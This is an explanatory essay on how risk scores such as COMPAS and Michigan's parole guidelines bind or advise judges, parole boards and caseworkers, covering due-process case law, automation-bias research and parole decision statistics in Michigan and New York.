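# Override Authority and Deference to Risk Scores among Caseworkers and Hearing Officers

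## How a score can bind the official who decides

Risk and needs instruments are fixed procedures that turn facts about a person into a score or a category. Some are points tables a clerk can add up by hand, and others are statistical models. Parole boards, courts, child protection agencies and care assessors use them to help decide who goes free, which family an investigator visits and how many hours of help a disabled person receives. In most of these settings an official still signs the decision. Laws differ widely in how far that official may disagree with the score and in how much chance the person assessed has of changing the result.

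Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a presentence report with a printout from COMPAS, a commercial risk instrument that Northpointe designed for corrections departments. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its ten-point scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk tools, and imposed consecutive sentences that included six years of confinement. Loomis objected that he could not check a score whose formula Northpointe kept secret, that the score described a group rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all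 three objections in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use such scores.

### Four strengths of a score

The sentencing judge was free to disregard the printout, which made its score advisory. An official may follow or ignore an advisory score without giving reasons. Other laws give officials less discretion. Under a default, the computed outcome takes effect unless an official acts to change it. A presumptive score determines the outcome unless someone shows stated grounds for a different one. A binding score determines the outcome, or bars the person from a hearing, and no official can override it.

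An override is any decision that differs from the score's recommendation or default. The usual term in parole, pretrial and registration law is "departure", and the law usually requires grounds or reasons for one.

| Strength | Who may override | On what grounds | With what record | With whose approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The official who decides | Any | None for the override itself, though the law may require reasons for the decision as a whole | Nobody's |
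| Default | An official who acts before the outcome takes effect | Often any | At least an entry that changes the outcome; some agencies want a written justification | Nobody's in some agencies, a supervisor's in others |
| Presumptive | The official or panel that the law names | Only those that the statute, rule or case law allows | Reasons that a reviewer can test against the allowed grounds | Depends on the scheme; a court or appeal body may check afterwards |
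| Binding | Nobody | None | None | Nobody can approve one |

Real schemes mix these types. The same instrument can also bind some officials more than others. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with an instrument like COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, and Northpointe's guide encouraged staff to override the computed risk where their professional judgment differed. The judge later saw the same score as one item in a report.

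Paperwork requirements can also make a score more binding. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override. The score may formally be only a default, but because overriding it takes these extra steps and agreeing takes none, it becomes somewhat more presumptive without any change in the law.

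When a score is binding, the person being scored can still dispute the information used to calculate it, such as an arrest that belongs to someone else or a wrong date of birth. Otherwise, they can only challenge the rule itself, which usually means a lawsuit.

### What a fair hearing requires

The Fourteenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution forbids states to take a person's liberty or property without due process of law. For people facing a government agency, the usual starting point is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case about welfare payments in New York City. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified first discussed it with the recipient, then recommended termination to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official for a review. The recipient could send that official a written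 statement but could not appear in person. If the official upheld the finding, payments stopped at once, and a full hearing was available only afterwards.

The Court held that the hearing had to take place before benefits were cut off, because a destitute person cannot wait for the money and can hardly fight the agency while looking for food. It required notice that gave the reasons and a real chance to answer them by speaking, presenting evidence, questioning adverse witnesses and bringing a lawyer if the recipient could find one. It did not require a trial. Written arguments alone were not enough, since many recipients could not write effectively and could not adjust a letter to whatever turned out to concern the person reading it. The caseworker could not speak for the recipient either, having gathered the facts for the agency's side.

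The Court accepted in principle the seven days' notice and the content of the letter. It rejected the procedure because recipients could not appear before the official who finally determined their eligibility. It also required that official to be impartial, to have taken no part in the decision under review, to decide only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and to give reasons.

So a fair hearing needs notice, a chance to answer, and a decision maker able to change the result. Scores put the most strain on the last requirement. A hearing officer, such as an administrative law judge who hears a challenge to an agency's decision, can be patient and impartial and still lack the power to depart from a computed figure. *Goldberg* did not involve that problem, because New York's reviewing official could keep the payments going. Its reasoning still applies, because a right to address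 the person who decides is of little use if the formula has left that person nothing to decide. The standard of review, which governs how freely a reviewing body may replace the first decision with its own, also matters. Under de novo review, the body decides the matter afresh, without deference to the first decision. Under narrower standards, it may have to uphold a decision it would not have made.

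Justice Black dissented in *Goldberg*. He complained that the majority was simply weighing the recipient's interest against the government's, and that nobody could tell where tomorrow's balance would fall. Six years later the Court struck a different one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, from 1976, the justices held that the government could stop Social Security disability payments without an evidentiary hearing beforehand. They set out three factors for deciding how much procedure a situation demands:

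- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of more procedure.

Both sides in a dispute about a score can use the second *Mathews* factor. An agency can argue that a consistent instrument makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers do, so another hearing would add little. The person can answer that a hearing catches what an instrument misses, such as a false entry or a circumstance that the formula doesn't include. If a legislature makes the score binding, however, the hearing officer can correct the false entry but can't act on the missing circumstance. That makes the hearing less useful, which weakens the person's claim to one under *Mathews*.

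### Considering a score without letting it decide

An advisory score raises the opposite worry, that officials who are free to disagree with it will not do so. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin addressed this by ruling that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine the outcome. A judge may consider the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

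Each presentence report with a COMPAS score must now carry written cautions. They tell the judge, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that nobody had yet validated the instrument on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies question whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.

The court addressed the formula's secrecy by reasoning that Loomis had seen the same printout as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history. That meets only part of what *Goldberg* required, which was disclosure of the government's evidence so that the person can show it to be untrue. Loomis could show that an answer was false, but not that the formula gave a true answer too much weight. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the decision, wrote that the court had repeatedly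 asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She would have required judges to discuss the instrument's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

The harder difficulty is the word "determinative". It could mean that the sentence would have been different without the score. Green reads the judgment this way and calls it circular, because if the score may not alter any decision, there is no reason to show it to the judge. Alternatively, a score could be determinative only when nothing else supports the outcome. Other evidence will often support a range of outcomes, and the score could then influence which one the judge chooses. On this reading, however, a defendant can be refused probation because of a high score while the record shows plenty of other reasons for the refusal.

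The justices drew on both readings. They asked for independent support, but they were also reassured by the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to settle the matter by allowing judges to "consider" the score but not to "rely" on it, which mostly restates the difficulty in different words. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, said in a ProPublica report that ran as Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, other things being equal, a high score will make it much less likely that someone gets the minimum sentence or avoids prison.

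### Agreement and deference

Whether Slobogin is right is a question of fact, but agencies cannot answer it with the agreement rate, the figure they most often have. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the official's decision matches the score's recommendation, whereas deference is how much the score changes the decision the official would have made in the same case without it.

The rate at which an official agrees with a score does not show how much the official defers to it. Suppose an instrument recommends refusal in 30 of 100 cases, and two officials each refuse 24 of those 30, so each agrees with 80 per cent of the recommended refusals. Suppose also that each could decide the 30 cases again without seeing the score. The first refuses the same 24 people because she reached her view from the file, so her deference is zero. The second refuses only 12 of his original 24, so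 the score accounts for his other 12 refusals.

The agreement rate also depends on which cases are counted, even when the officials' decisions stay the same. If both officials approve 63 of the 70 cases in which the instrument recommends approval, their agreement over all 100 cases is 87 per cent.

Once an official has seen a score, researchers cannot observe what that official would have decided without it, so they need other comparisons. They can hide the score in a random half of similar cases, give different officials the same file with different scores, or look for an accident that changed some scores but not the people being scored. Comparing decisions before and after an agency adopts an instrument is weaker evidence, because the caseload and the agency's policy may also have changed. An official's own account is weaker still. The judge who sentenced Loomis may have been right that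 the score made no difference, but he had not decided the case without it.

Green notes that European and British data protection authorities warn in their guidance that a decision should count as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. High agreement is a reason to look closer, but an independent official using a good instrument will also agree with it most of the time. A rule that penalizes agreement could push her to override correct scores.

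### Automation bias and selective acceptance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computed recommendation without checking it against other evidence. Green describes two resulting errors. An official may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow the system's advice despite contrary evidence. He cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. The literature review in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) links over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure, which most caseworkers would recognise. It also describes algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgment even when they have evidence that the algorithm is more accurate.

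Officials can also accept scores selectively, taking those that confirm what they already believe and discounting the rest. Two experiments tested for this and for automation bias. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants then tended to follow the prediction when it forecast low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between algorithm and expert.

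The first result shows only that participants gave the machine no more weight than an expert, and they may have relied on both. The second is more troubling for anyone who counts on human discretion to correct a biased score, because participants used their discretion in line with the stereotype. Green cites several studies with similar findings, in which American judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

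### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

Green uses evidence of this kind to argue against human oversight policies in general. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that call for a human check on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He first argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust that output more even when it is wrong.

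The second claim depends on the first. If human oversight does not work, promising it does harm, because the promise lets an agency adopt an instrument that it could not otherwise defend. The agency can advertise the algorithm as more accurate than its staff and then, when critics find errors, point to the staff as the safeguard. Whoever signed the decision gets the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false facial recognition match, the software vendors and later the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief's department had chosen to use a system that he admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green proposes that, before using an instrument, agencies justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval.

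The best reply is a case in which oversight worked. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines the decisions people make when given wrong scores, and Green concedes that staff at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many algorithmic errors. Those errors would have stood if the score had been binding. The paper also cites earlier research in which making people answer to others for their decisions reduced automation bias. If that holds for caseworkers, the failures Green collects may be due as much to hurried and unaccountable working conditions as to any fixed limit of human judgment.

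This seems enough to refute the strong form of Green's first claim, that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms at all. He has contrary evidence, including research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse, but the disagreement is then over which officials succeed and under what conditions. His second claim holds up better because good work by hotline staff does not answer it. He argues that even a reliable human check would let agency leaders and vendors pass responsibility down to front-line staff.

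Green treats how much improvement is possible as an open empirical question. He reports some success with having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and he wants researchers to test the rules that require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Until then, those rules deserve some suspicion because they require an explanation only from officials who disagree with the score. Wisconsin's court, by contrast, requires judges to give independent reasons for a sentence even when it matches the score.

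## Michigan: parole guidelines and substantial and compelling reasons

Michigan's parole board must give written reasons when it denies parole to someone with a high guideline score or grants it to someone with a low one. Formally, this makes the score presumptive at both ends of the scale. The board may decide either way when a score falls in the middle band.

A Michigan judge usually sentences a person convicted of a felony to a range, such as 20 to 40 years. Once the prisoner has served the minimum, less any credits for good behaviour, a three-member panel of the parole board decides by majority vote whether to release them before the maximum. The panel may do so only with "reasonable assurance" that the prisoner will not become a menace to society. Section 33e of the Michigan Legislature's *Corrections Code of 1953* (MCL 791.233e) sets the rule on scores.

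### How the score is built

The instrument is a points table with eight sections: current offence, prior record, conduct in prison, statistical risk, age, programmes, mental health and housing. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Parole Guidelines* (2008) contains the scoring grids in an attachment, which the department revised in 2010. In most sections, the grid staff use depends on whether the prisoner has served less than three years, three to seven, or more than seven. A clean conduct record adds 3 points for a short-term prisoner and 8 for a long-term one. Statistical risk can move a short-term prisoner's total by 9 points in either direction, but a long-term prisoner's by only 3.

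The risk section takes its categories from a separate screening. In the Michigan Court of Appeals' *In re Parole of Elias* (2011), a case about a woman who had served about 25 years for murder, the categories came from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool in the *Loomis* case. A clerk could complete the rest of the table by hand.

The mental health and housing sections matter only for some prisoners. The mental health section subtracts five points for a history of sexual offending linked to a compulsive, deviant or psychotic state, or four if therapy reports show significant improvement. This section covers anyone serving a sentence for criminal sexual conduct. The housing section subtracts 20 points from prisoners whose own management points put them in the highest security level.

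Take an invented prisoner, Cole, aged 26, who has served four years for a robbery in which he stabbed the victim.

| Section | Cole's facts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Current offence | Weapon (−1) and serious injury (−2) | −2 |
| Prior record | One felony conviction, one failed probation, on probation at the time of the robbery, juvenile probation for a non-assaultive offence (4 points) | 0 |
| Conduct | No major misconduct, no increase in security level | +5 |
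| Statistical risk | High for assault, middle for property crime | −4 |
| Age | 26 | −1 |
| Programmes | All completed adequately, none rated excellent | +2 |
| Mental health | No sexual offence | 0 |
| Housing | Not in the highest security level | 0 |
| Preliminary total | | 0 |

A final score of +3 or more means a "high probability of parole", −12 to +2 an average one, and −13 or less a low one. Before finalizing the score, staff raise any preliminary total of −12 through +3 to +4 if the prisoner has no more than six prior-record points, is not serving a sentence for criminal sexual conduct, and either has no conduct points or is at least 45. Cole meets all three conditions, so his preliminary 0 becomes a final +4, which moves him from the average band to the high one.

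Suppose he had received one ordinary misconduct ticket three years ago. His conduct score would fall from +5 to +4, and he would also lose the adjustment. His total would then be −1, in the average band, where the board can deny him parole without substantial and compelling reasons.

The department can also move the bands. When Elias first came up for parole in 2006, a score of +3 counted as average, but by 2010 it counted as high. The Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Parole of McBrayer* (2023) gives the same +3 threshold, citing the department's October 2022 edition. The boundary at −13 and the grids used for Cole come from the 2010 edition. Since December 2018, the department has had to notify the legislature's corrections committees immediately of any change to the scoring, including the number of points that count as high.

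### From an open phrase to a closed list

The Michigan Legislature added section 33e in 1992. As worded then, it required the department's director to make the parole board "follow the parole guidelines" once the detailed rules took effect. The next subsection let the board depart from the guidelines in either direction for "substantial and compelling reasons stated in writing", a phrase the statute did not define.

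Critics said the board took advantage of this. Safe & Just Michigan's *Objective Parole Reform for Low-Risk Offenders* (2018), a campaign fact sheet, argued that the board read "substantial and compelling reasons" very loosely and often seemed to deny low-risk prisoners parole because of individual members' reactions to the crime. The ACLU of Michigan gave "lacks empathy" as an example of an opinion the board could write down without evidence.

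The House Fiscal Agency's *Objective, Evidence-Based Parole* (2018), a legislative staff analysis, describes a 2015 bill that would have created a presumption that prisoners with high parole guidelines scores were not a menace and should be released after their minimum sentence, unless the board had substantial and compelling reasons to keep them. The bill passed the House but failed in the Senate. A later bill dropped the presumption, stated that nobody is entitled to parole, and focused on the board's reasons for denying it. The corrections department and the prosecutors' association were neutral on the later bill, and the attorney general's department opposed it.

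That bill became the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 339* (2018), in force from 12 December 2018. A departure in either direction now needs "substantial and compelling objective reasons" in writing. For refusing a prisoner with a high score, the act allows only these grounds:

- a pattern of behaviour in prison that shows a substantial risk to the public, including major misconduct or new convictions;
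- refusal to take part in programmes that the department ordered to reduce risk;
- verified, objective evidence of substantial harm to a victim that could not have been available at sentencing;
- a threat to harm someone after release;
- objective evidence of conduct since sentencing, not already scored, that shows a high risk;
- being a suspect in an unsolved case under active investigation;
- a pending felony charge, or a request from another jurisdiction to hold the prisoner;
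- an unfinished programme that is not available outside, where nobody can adequately manage the risk in the community until the prisoner completes it;
- another law that bars release;
- a parole plan that does not deal adequately with the prisoner's risks and needs;
- a psychological evaluation from the past three years that finds a high risk.

The list removes the most common complaint, because the board can no longer refuse a high scorer on the grounds that the crime was terrible or that he showed too little remorse. But several of the listed reasons still leave room for judgement, above all the quality of a parole plan. A psychologist who considers a prisoner unrepentant may rate him as high risk for that reason. Major misconduct can count twice, once in the score and again as a reason for departing from it. The board can also keep someone in prison solely because the police suspect him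 of a crime, even if they have not charged him. This reason is objective in that anyone can verify that an investigation exists, but an investigation is weak evidence that the prisoner did anything.

A prisoner can remedy some grounds for denial. If the board rejects his parole plan, it must explain the deficiencies in detail so that he can fix them. If he has not finished a programme, the board may deny parole for up to a year on that ground, but it must consider him again within 30 days of his completing the programme.

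The closed list applies only when the board refuses parole to a high scorer. To release a low scorer, the board needs an objective reason, but it need not be one of the eleven on the list. The new wording covers only prisoners whose controlling offence, usually the one with the longest sentence, took place on or after 12 December 2018, and the list does not apply to anyone serving life. Someone who began a 20-to-40-year sentence in 2015 could still come before the board under the 1992 wording in the 2050s. The House Fiscal Agency set out the argument for including existing prisoners, which was that the change would alter neither their sentences nor their earliest release dates.

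The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 28* (2022) allows the parole board to wait longer before its next review after refusing parole. High and average scorers normally get a new review at least once a year, and low scorers every two years. A majority of the full board can now postpone the next review for up to five years, even for high scorers, but only if it finds that it had no interest in granting parole, that reviews on the normal schedule would further harm a victim or surviving relatives, that only waiving that schedule can mitigate the harm, and that the circumstances are unique. The text current through Public Act 12 of 2025 lists no later amendment.

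### Elias and the meaning of a compelling reason

For older offences, judges still have to decide what "substantial and compelling" means. In *People v. Babcock*, a 2003 case about departures from sentencing guidelines, the Michigan Supreme Court limited such reasons to exceptional cases. The reason had to be objective, so that others could verify it, had to grab the court's attention "keenly or irresistibly", and had to matter a good deal to the length of the sentence.

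In *Elias*, the Michigan Court of Appeals applied only part of that test to parole. It kept the requirements that reasons grab attention and be of considerable worth, but dropped the requirement that they be objective. The law requires the board to consider a prisoner's "mental and social attitude", which nobody can assess without some subjective judgement. The court added only that a refusal of parole would be more likely to be upheld if the board's reasons were objective and verifiable.

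A jury convicted Michelle Elias in 1985 of murdering her girlfriend's husband. She shot him from an upstairs window of his house and then again at close range. In prison she collected 35 major misconduct tickets up to 2003 and none afterwards. The board refused her parole in 2006, when her score was average. It refused her again in October 2007, December 2008 and May 2009, although her score was high each time. Its written reasons were that she lacked insight into her crime and, in 2007, that she had shown no remorse.

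Elias's score had reached +15 by March 2009, two months before the last refusal, and was still +15 when the board granted parole in February 2010. Clean conduct contributed 8 of those points, and the offence took away only 2. The therapy report dated from 2006 and the COMPAS report from 2008, so both had been in the file for earlier refusals. After a new interview, a board member wrote that Elias had insight and that he felt she would do well.

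The county prosecutor appealed, and a trial judge reversed the grant, partly because he could not reconcile how the board had used the same therapy report to refuse parole and then to grant it. The appeal court reinstated the grant. It held that a new panel could reasonably conclude that Elias had changed since the reports, and that conflicting evidence does not make a decision unlawful. It also criticised the judge for relying too heavily on facts that could never change. The sentencing judge had already taken the murder into account, and the guidelines score only the last five years of misconduct.

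The ruling helped Elias, but its reasoning also makes the earlier refusals hard to criticize. If a board member's impression of someone's insight is a legitimate ground, the board can justify almost any refusal. This is the best argument for the 2018 list, under which the same three explanations would not have been enough to refuse parole.

### McBrayer: grounds for refusal do not forbid release

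In *McBrayer*, by contrast, the board wanted to follow the score, and the courts repeatedly stopped it. In 1994 Richard McBrayer pleaded guilty to two counts of first-degree criminal sexual conduct against his stepdaughter, who was between 12 and 14 when he abused her, and he was sentenced to 20 to 40 years. The board granted him parole in 2011, 2015 and 2018, and each time a court overturned the grant after the victim or the prosecutor appealed. He was out of prison during two of the appeals and was returned when he lost.

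In November 2020 the board granted McBrayer parole a fourth time. His score was +11. He had completed sex-offender therapy, had no major misconduct in 27 years, and had not violated his conditions during his previous release. The circuit court reversed the grant, and a divided Court of Appeals agreed. The majority cited the gravity of the crimes, the lasting harm to the victim, doubts about his rehabilitation, and a plan for him to live in the county next to hers. It held that these were substantial and compelling reasons to refuse parole and that the board should therefore have refused it.

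The Michigan Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in July 2023. Under the statute, the board "may" depart from the guidelines for substantial and compelling reasons, but the lower court had in effect read "may" as "must". A reviewing court must first decide whether there are such reasons to deny parole to a high scorer. If there are, it must then decide whether granting parole anyway was a clear abuse of discretion, meaning an outcome outside the range of reasonable and principled ones. The evidence in McBrayer's favor was strong enough to put his parole within that range, even if a judge would have decided differently.

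A parole grant could still fail this test if the reasons against release are so serious that no reasonable board would ignore them. The board does not have to write anything when it follows a high score, so the justices told reviewing courts to search the record for reasons the board might have overlooked. They also noted that McBrayer's mandatory release date was in July 2026. The practical choice was therefore between a few years of parole supervision and a later release without supervision.

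Justice Bolden agreed with the result but was troubled by McBrayer's planned address. The victim believed she had seen McBrayer in his car near her home during an earlier release, and he had asked to live farther away. The new plan relied on a GPS device and a ban on entering her county. A risk score could not resolve that problem, and the court's ruling left it to the board.

The court added that the 2018 amendment narrows the board's power to depart from the guidelines but leaves this deferential review unchanged. For newer offences, that ought to make a prosecutor's appeal harder. The Court of Appeals gave heavy weight to the gravity of the crime, but the board can no longer refuse parole to a high scorer on that ground.

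### Who can enforce the rule

Only prosecutors and victims can appeal a parole decision, and only when the board grants parole. They need the circuit court's permission and must show that the board clearly abused its discretion or violated the constitution, a statute, a rule or a written agency regulation. According to *Appeals From and Objections to Parole Board Decisions*, a Michigan Courts guide for judges, prisoners can obtain judicial review of a denial only in circumstances that would justify a habeas corpus complaint or another special writ.

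Prisoners could once appeal the parole board's decisions. CAPPS's *The Michigan parole process* (2013), from a group that campaigned on prison spending, called for restoring that right and described judicial review as critical to enforcing the guidelines. The rule about written reasons makes more sense when prisoners can appeal. A 1999 state Supreme Court decision, which *Elias* cites, required the board to explain its decisions well enough for "meaningful appellate review". A prisoner with a high score still receives that explanation but ordinarily can't challenge it in court.

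In *Crump v. Lafler* (2011), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Michigan, held that the state's parole system gives prisoners no protected liberty interest in release. This is true even for prisoners who score as having a high probability of parole, because the board keeps the discretion to refuse them. Without such an interest, the Fourteenth Amendment does not require the kind of hearing that *Goldberg* required for welfare recipients, and courts do not apply the *Mathews* balancing test.

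The Sixth Circuit's ruling is hard to reconcile with decisions of Michigan's own courts. *Elias* and *McBrayer* both state that the board is "required" to grant parole to a high scorer unless it finds substantial and compelling reasons not to. The two positions are compatible only if the board owes a duty that the prisoner cannot enforce. After the Sixth Circuit ruled, the legislature limited the board to a closed list of grounds for denying parole to high scorers, which gives them more reason to expect release than the phrase "substantial and compelling reasons" did alone. But the same reform stated that there is no entitlement to parole, and a federal court would probably give that statement a good deal of weight.

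The department's policy requires an interview with the prisoner before the board departs from a high or low score, and at least one member of the deciding panel conducts it. The prisoner may present evidence and bring a representative, though not a lawyer or another prisoner. *Elias* describes the interview as an informal meeting with none of the procedures of a contested hearing. The interview can still matter more than the score, as Elias's parole denials and eventual release show.

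He can also file a grievance about his score. Under the Michigan Department of Corrections' 2008 policy, prisoners may challenge the calculation and the accuracy of the facts behind it, but not the weights, the bands or the board's decision. If staff find an error in a score that the board has already used, they must recalculate it and the board must reconsider the case. That could be decisive for Cole, because removing one false misconduct ticket would move him from average to high. Elias's scoresheet also contained an error. Staff treated her as having a criminal record before the murder, and the appeal court thought her score of +15 should probably have been higher.

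A board member who votes to release a high scorer may have to defend the decision in court for years, while one who votes to refuse parole can expect no appeal. The state can argue that the board refuses parole more than 3,000 times a year and that many of those prisoners would sue if they could. But the legislature could let only high scorers appeal, and only on whether the board had one of the eleven grounds, which would cover less than a third of refusals.

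### How often the board refuses high scorers

The Michigan Department of Corrections reports the board's decisions by score band. Its *Parole Board Decisions Report* (2019) covers the twelve months to November 2018, which ended just before the new wording took effect. The 2021 report of the same name covers June 2020 to May 2021. Both count decisions, so a prisoner whom the board considers twice in a year can appear twice.

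| Period and score band | Decisions | Granted | Denied | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2017–Nov 2018, high | 8,080 | 5,029 (62%) | 1,111 (14%) | 1,940 (24%) |
| Dec 2017–Nov 2018, average | 7,381 | 3,483 (47%) | 1,863 (25%) | 2,035 (28%) |
| Dec 2017–Nov 2018, low | 1,033 | 223 (22%) | 664 (64%) | 146 (14%) |
| Jun 2020–May 2021, high | 6,025 | 3,489 (58%) | 902 (15%) | 1,634 (27%) |
| Jun 2020–May 2021, average | 6,429 | 2,710 (42%) | 1,935 (30%) | 1,784 (28%) |
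| Jun 2020–May 2021, low | 944 | 135 (14%) | 663 (70%) | 146 (15%) |

The board refused parole to high scorers in about one in seven decisions before the reform and at nearly the same rate in 2020–21. Excluding deferrals, the refusal rate rose from 18 per cent before the reform to 21 per cent in 2020–21. Deferrals also keep high scorers in prison for the time being. Across all score bands, the board made most deferrals to wait for a current therapy or psychological report.

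These figures cannot show whether the 2018 act worked. The later report does not separate prisoners by date of offence, and prisoners whose crimes were less than two and a half years old by May 2021 could have reached the board only if they had short minimum sentences. Grants also fell in every band, so something other than the new list probably affected them.

*Michigan Parole Data* (Senate Fiscal Agency, 2023) gives a longer series, in which the share of all parole decisions that ended in a grant fell from 72 per cent in 2017 to 43 per cent in 2018. The number of decisions rose by more than 6,000 in the same year, which suggests that at least part of the fall came from a change in what the department counted. In the department's own report for the year to November 2018, grants make up 72 per cent of decisions if deferrals are excluded, the same share as in 2017.

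According to the department, the board paroled fewer than 40 per cent of eligible prisoners by 2000 and about 72 per cent by early 2018, after new policies and training for its members. The legislature did not change the words "substantial and compelling reasons" during that period. The rates cover prisoners in every score band, and the caseload may have changed, but they suggest that the board's policy can matter more than the statutory test.

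The reported reasons don't help either, because the department coded almost every denial as "Risk to Community" (3,634 of 3,643 in the earlier period and all 3,508 in the later one). The 2018 act requires more detailed reporting. By 1 March each year, the department must tell the legislature's corrections committees how many high-scoring prisoners the board denied parole under each of the eleven grounds, and how long those prisoners have stayed in prison past their minimum sentences.

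## New York: parole and sex offender registration hearings

A New York prisoner can challenge a denial of parole in court, which a Michigan prisoner ordinarily cannot do. New York's board must explain its decision when it denies parole to someone whose scores favor release, but the standard is much lower than Michigan's requirement of substantial and compelling reasons. A judge who finds the explanation inadequate only sends the case back to the board. By contrast, when the state decides how strictly to register a sex offender, a judge starts from a points total, hears both sides on it, and can set a different risk level.

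Despite its name, New York's Supreme Court is a trial court. Appeals go to one of four departments of the Appellate Division, and then to the Court of Appeals, the highest court in the state.

### What the parole board must explain

The parole board decides whether to release people whose sentence is a range, such as 20 years to life. People serving a fixed term may qualify for conditional release instead, according to *Chapter 32 Parole* (2025) in Columbia Law School's manual for prisoners.

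The New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Parole release decision-making* (9 NYCRR 8002.2(a)) requires risk and needs principles to "guide" the parole board. These include a prisoner's scores on a periodically validated instrument, if the corrections department has prepared them. When the board refuses release and departs from the scores, it must specify any scale from which it departed and give an individualized reason. *Post-interview requirements and considerations*, in the same regulations, requires that the prisoner receive the refusal in writing within two weeks of the interview. The reasons must be detailed, specific to the person and "non-conclusory", so the board cannot simply repeat the words of the statute.

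The instrument is COMPAS, the commercial statistical tool from the *Loomis* case. It gives the board separate scales, with results like low, medium or high, and a recommended level of supervision after release. A 2020 ruling from the New York State Unified Court System involved a prisoner named Hill who had the lowest supervision level, reflecting a low risk of future felony violence, arrest and absconding.

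The parole board did not always use COMPAS. In *Matter of Malerba v Evans* (2013), the New York Appellate Division annulled a parole refusal because the board had decided without a COMPAS assessment. The state adopted new parole regulations in 2014, and in September 2016 it proposed amending the section that now contains the departure rule. The New York State Bar Association Committee on Civil Rights welcomed the state's apparent intention to give risk and needs principles a greater role.

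COMPAS's role in parole decisions is still between advisory and presumptive. The board can release a high-risk prisoner without explaining why it disagreed with COMPAS. It must give a reason for refusing to release a low-risk prisoner, but it isn't limited to a set list of reasons.

The statute leaves a bigger gap. Before granting parole, the board must consider whether the prisoner will probably live at liberty without breaking the law, whether release is compatible with the welfare of society, and whether release would "so deprecate the seriousness" of the crime as to undermine respect for law. COMPAS is relevant mainly to the first consideration. A board could therefore accept that a prisoner is low risk on every scale but refuse parole because of his crime, and the rule, read literally, would not treat that as a departure.

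### How courts have enforced the parole rule

Susan Cobaugh was serving 20 years to life for paying a man to kill her business partner, whose life their joint venture had insured for $7.5 million. At her parole interview in November 2024, a commissioner acknowledged that her COMPAS results were "low and unlikely" in every category. The board denied her parole the same day. It departed from her score on one scale, absconding, because she had left New York after the murder about twenty years earlier.

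Justice Rosado (2025), in *Matter of Cobaugh v New York State Bd. of Parole*, vacated the refusal. The board had arguably met the rule's literal requirements by naming a scale and giving a reason drawn from Cobaugh's own history, but Rosado faulted it for not weighing two decades of rehabilitation against the risk of absconding. She also faulted it for not discussing the other scales, from which it had not claimed to depart. The board had said nothing about Cobaugh's job and housing plans, and the first 15 of the transcript's 26 pages dealt only with the crime. Because the record had so many failings, the ruling does not settle whether a better paragraph about absconding would have saved the refusal.

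The board suggested writing a more detailed decision. Rosado instead ordered a new interview within 60 days before different commissioners, because the old interview had also neglected the evidence. She called the new interview "de novo," but the board still makes the new decision, and she expressly left open the possibility that the new panel would refuse Cobaugh again.

This was the second time Cobaugh had won a new interview because the board had not adequately explained a refusal. The board's own appeals unit had ordered the first in September 2024, after a refusal in October 2023. Nearly two years after that first refusal, nobody outside the board had decided whether she should be released.

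Delay can also end a court challenge to a parole denial. *Appealing Denials of Parole Release in New York State* (2022), a guide from Sanctuary for Families, which had offered Cobaugh work, warns lawyers of the "need for speed" because a court may dismiss the challenge as moot. This can happen if the board interviews the prisoner again before the judge rules, since the earlier denial may no longer be in effect.

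Other courts have enforced the use of COMPAS in narrower ways. In *Matter of Karimzada v New York State Bd. of Parole* (2019), the parole board's appeals unit had upheld a denial of parole in the mistaken belief that the prisoner scored high for history of violence and risk of absconding, when both scores were medium. The New York Appellate Division held that the mistake might have affected the outcome, but it ordered only a new administrative appeal because the appeals unit had misread the scores.

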